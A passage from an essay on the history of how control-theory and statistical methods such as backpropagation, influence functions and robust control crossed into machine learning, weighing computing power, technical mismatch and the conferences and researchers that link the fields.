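However, neural-network researchers also rejected backpropagation because it wasn't guaranteed to find the best solution. When Rumelhart described it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck in local minima, points where no small step lowers the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. He spent more than a year on another method, the Boltzmann machine, before returning to backpropagation. Minsky raised the same objection. Hinton and Rumelhart were close collaborators, so a boundary between fields did not cause this delay.

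### Computing power and need

Another possible explanation is that machine learning researchers borrowed methods once they had computers fast enough to run them and systems important enough to need them. In that case, methods of very different ages should have reached machine learning at about the same time.

Researchers brought influence functions, min-max training and quadratic constraints to deep networks between 2014 and 2019, soon after such networks began to work well. The underlying ideas differed widely in age. Influence functions dated from 1974, the H-infinity criterion from 1981 and the general theory of quadratic constraints from 1997. If the boundary between fields had delayed each method by a similar amount, the older ones should have arrived earlier. Parrilo drew a similar timeline in his 2019 lecture, in which robust statistics began in the 1960s, robust control in the 1980s,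 robust optimization in the 1990s, robust economics in the 2000s and robust machine learning around 2015.

The timing has other possible causes. The number of machine-learning researchers grew rapidly in those years, so more people were looking for ideas to borrow. New software computed derivatives automatically, which made adversarial attacks and influence estimates much easier to program. Three methods are also a small sample.

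The need for robust control also varies between applications. In *Small World Models*, another post from his seminar, Recht doubts that most small robotics demonstrations need sophisticated robust control, though he accepts that complex aerospace systems do. On this view, much of the apparent neglect of these methods is sensible.

Backpropagation doesn't fit this explanation well, because the need for it was obvious in the 1960s. Bernard Widrow, who tried for years to train networks with two layers, said that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for such an algorithm. Minsky thought that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow, since the method typically needed 100,000 repetitions. Slow computers could explain why nobody trained impressive networks, but not why the method was missing from neural-network research. By a rough calculation, the smallest useful demonstration, a network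 with nine parameters, needs about 50 operations per repetition, or 5 million in all. The IBM 7094, a large computer of the 1960s, could do roughly 100,000 such operations per second, so it would have finished in about a minute. By the same estimate, NETtalk, a network from the 1980s with 18,629 parameters that learned to read text aloud, would have taken about 29 hours.

### Technical mismatch

A method can also fail to cross between fields because it doesn't fit the new system. If that is the reason, we would expect people to adopt it soon after someone removes the obstacle, and its use to stay limited where the obstacle remains.

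In the 1960s, artificial neurons could not be trained with backpropagation because their output was 1 if their total input passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. A small change to a weight in an early layer usually left the output unchanged, so the derivative was zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative at every neuron, so it could not determine how to adjust the early layers. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve makes the derivative positive, and the method then works. Widrow gave the threshold as the reason his group could not have used backpropagation.

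But switching to smooth neurons was easy, and researchers avoided it partly for social reasons. When Werbos showed Minsky recordings of continuously varying nerve activity, Minsky replied that biologists regarded a neuron as a device that fires or doesn't, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. Control engineers had no such commitment to the biology, so closer contact between the fields might have removed the mismatch sooner.

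Some obstacles remain for the other methods. The cumulative sum needs known distributions before and after a change, and often needs correct answers that arrive late. Quadratic constraints take a lot of computation on large networks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, credits control theory with helping to make aircraft and cars extremely unlikely to fail, and notes that machine learning has no similar guarantees. As Recht told Beyer, control engineers start from physical models, while machine-learning researchers start from data. Reading the same journals would not remove that difference.

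Influence functions are an exception. Researchers adopted the formula for deep networks even though these networks violate its assumptions, and argued about its accuracy afterwards. A mismatch seems to hinder adoption more when it prevents the calculation from running than when it only makes the answer unreliable.

### People and conferences that connect the fields

In 2015 Recht was hopeful about combining robust control with reinforcement learning, but his later posts are more sceptical. In *Reticulating Splines* he writes that people dislike robust control because it produces conservative policies, and that the software industry's habit of releasing a product and fixing it later has been very productive. He also warns that a controller can exploit quirks of a simulator that don't exist in the real world. In *At least it's an ethos?* he concludes that real robustness comes more from engineering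 expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes than from mathematical rigour.

Parrilo ended his lecture by asking how people will convince themselves that a deployed learning system works, whether by theorems or by extensive simulation, and how to "bridge across all these different cultures". He also asked whether a system that recognizes cats should meet the same standard as one whose failure could kill people.

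Carmen Amo Alonso brought methods from control theory to AI by changing fields herself. She told Scallan that she studied aerospace engineering because she wondered why planes can fly, then became more interested in why they are so safe. Her doctorate in control theory dealt with very large networks of connected systems, where the usual calculations take too much computing power. She showed that each part can coordinate with the whole by exchanging information only with its neighbours. ChatGPT appeared as she was finishing, and she moved to AI to apply the tools she had developed. Her path fits both the view that methods spread when researchers change fields and the view that need determines when they spread, since she moved only when AI systems had become important.

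Conferences have also linked the two fields more formally. The Learning for Dynamics and Control conference first met at MIT in May 2019, and Recht and Parrilo were among its early organizers. It publishes its papers in a machine-learning series. Seidman and colleagues presented their work on adversarial training as optimal control there in 2020. The main machine-learning conferences have also invited control theorists to speak. *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning*, the abstract of an invited talk at NeurIPS 2020, argues that learning systems often form feedback loops with their environment or with one another, and that control theory can identify limits on how well any such system can perform.

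It is hard to show that these meetings changed what developers do. Much of the exchange began earlier: Lessard, Recht and Packard released their analysis of training algorithms in 2014, and Dean and colleagues published their work on learning unknown linear systems in 2017. LipSDP appeared within weeks of the first conference, too soon to be a result of it. The conference may be as much a result of growing contact between the fields as a cause of it.

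No study seems to have tested the meeting's influence by comparing how often researchers used the other field's methods before and after attending, or by tracing a change in a deployed product to a paper presented there. The clearest changes so far are in research tools, some of which have moved from machine learning into control. For example, Junnarkar and colleagues certified their pendulum controller in 2026 using α,β-CROWN, a verifier that machine-learning researchers had built.
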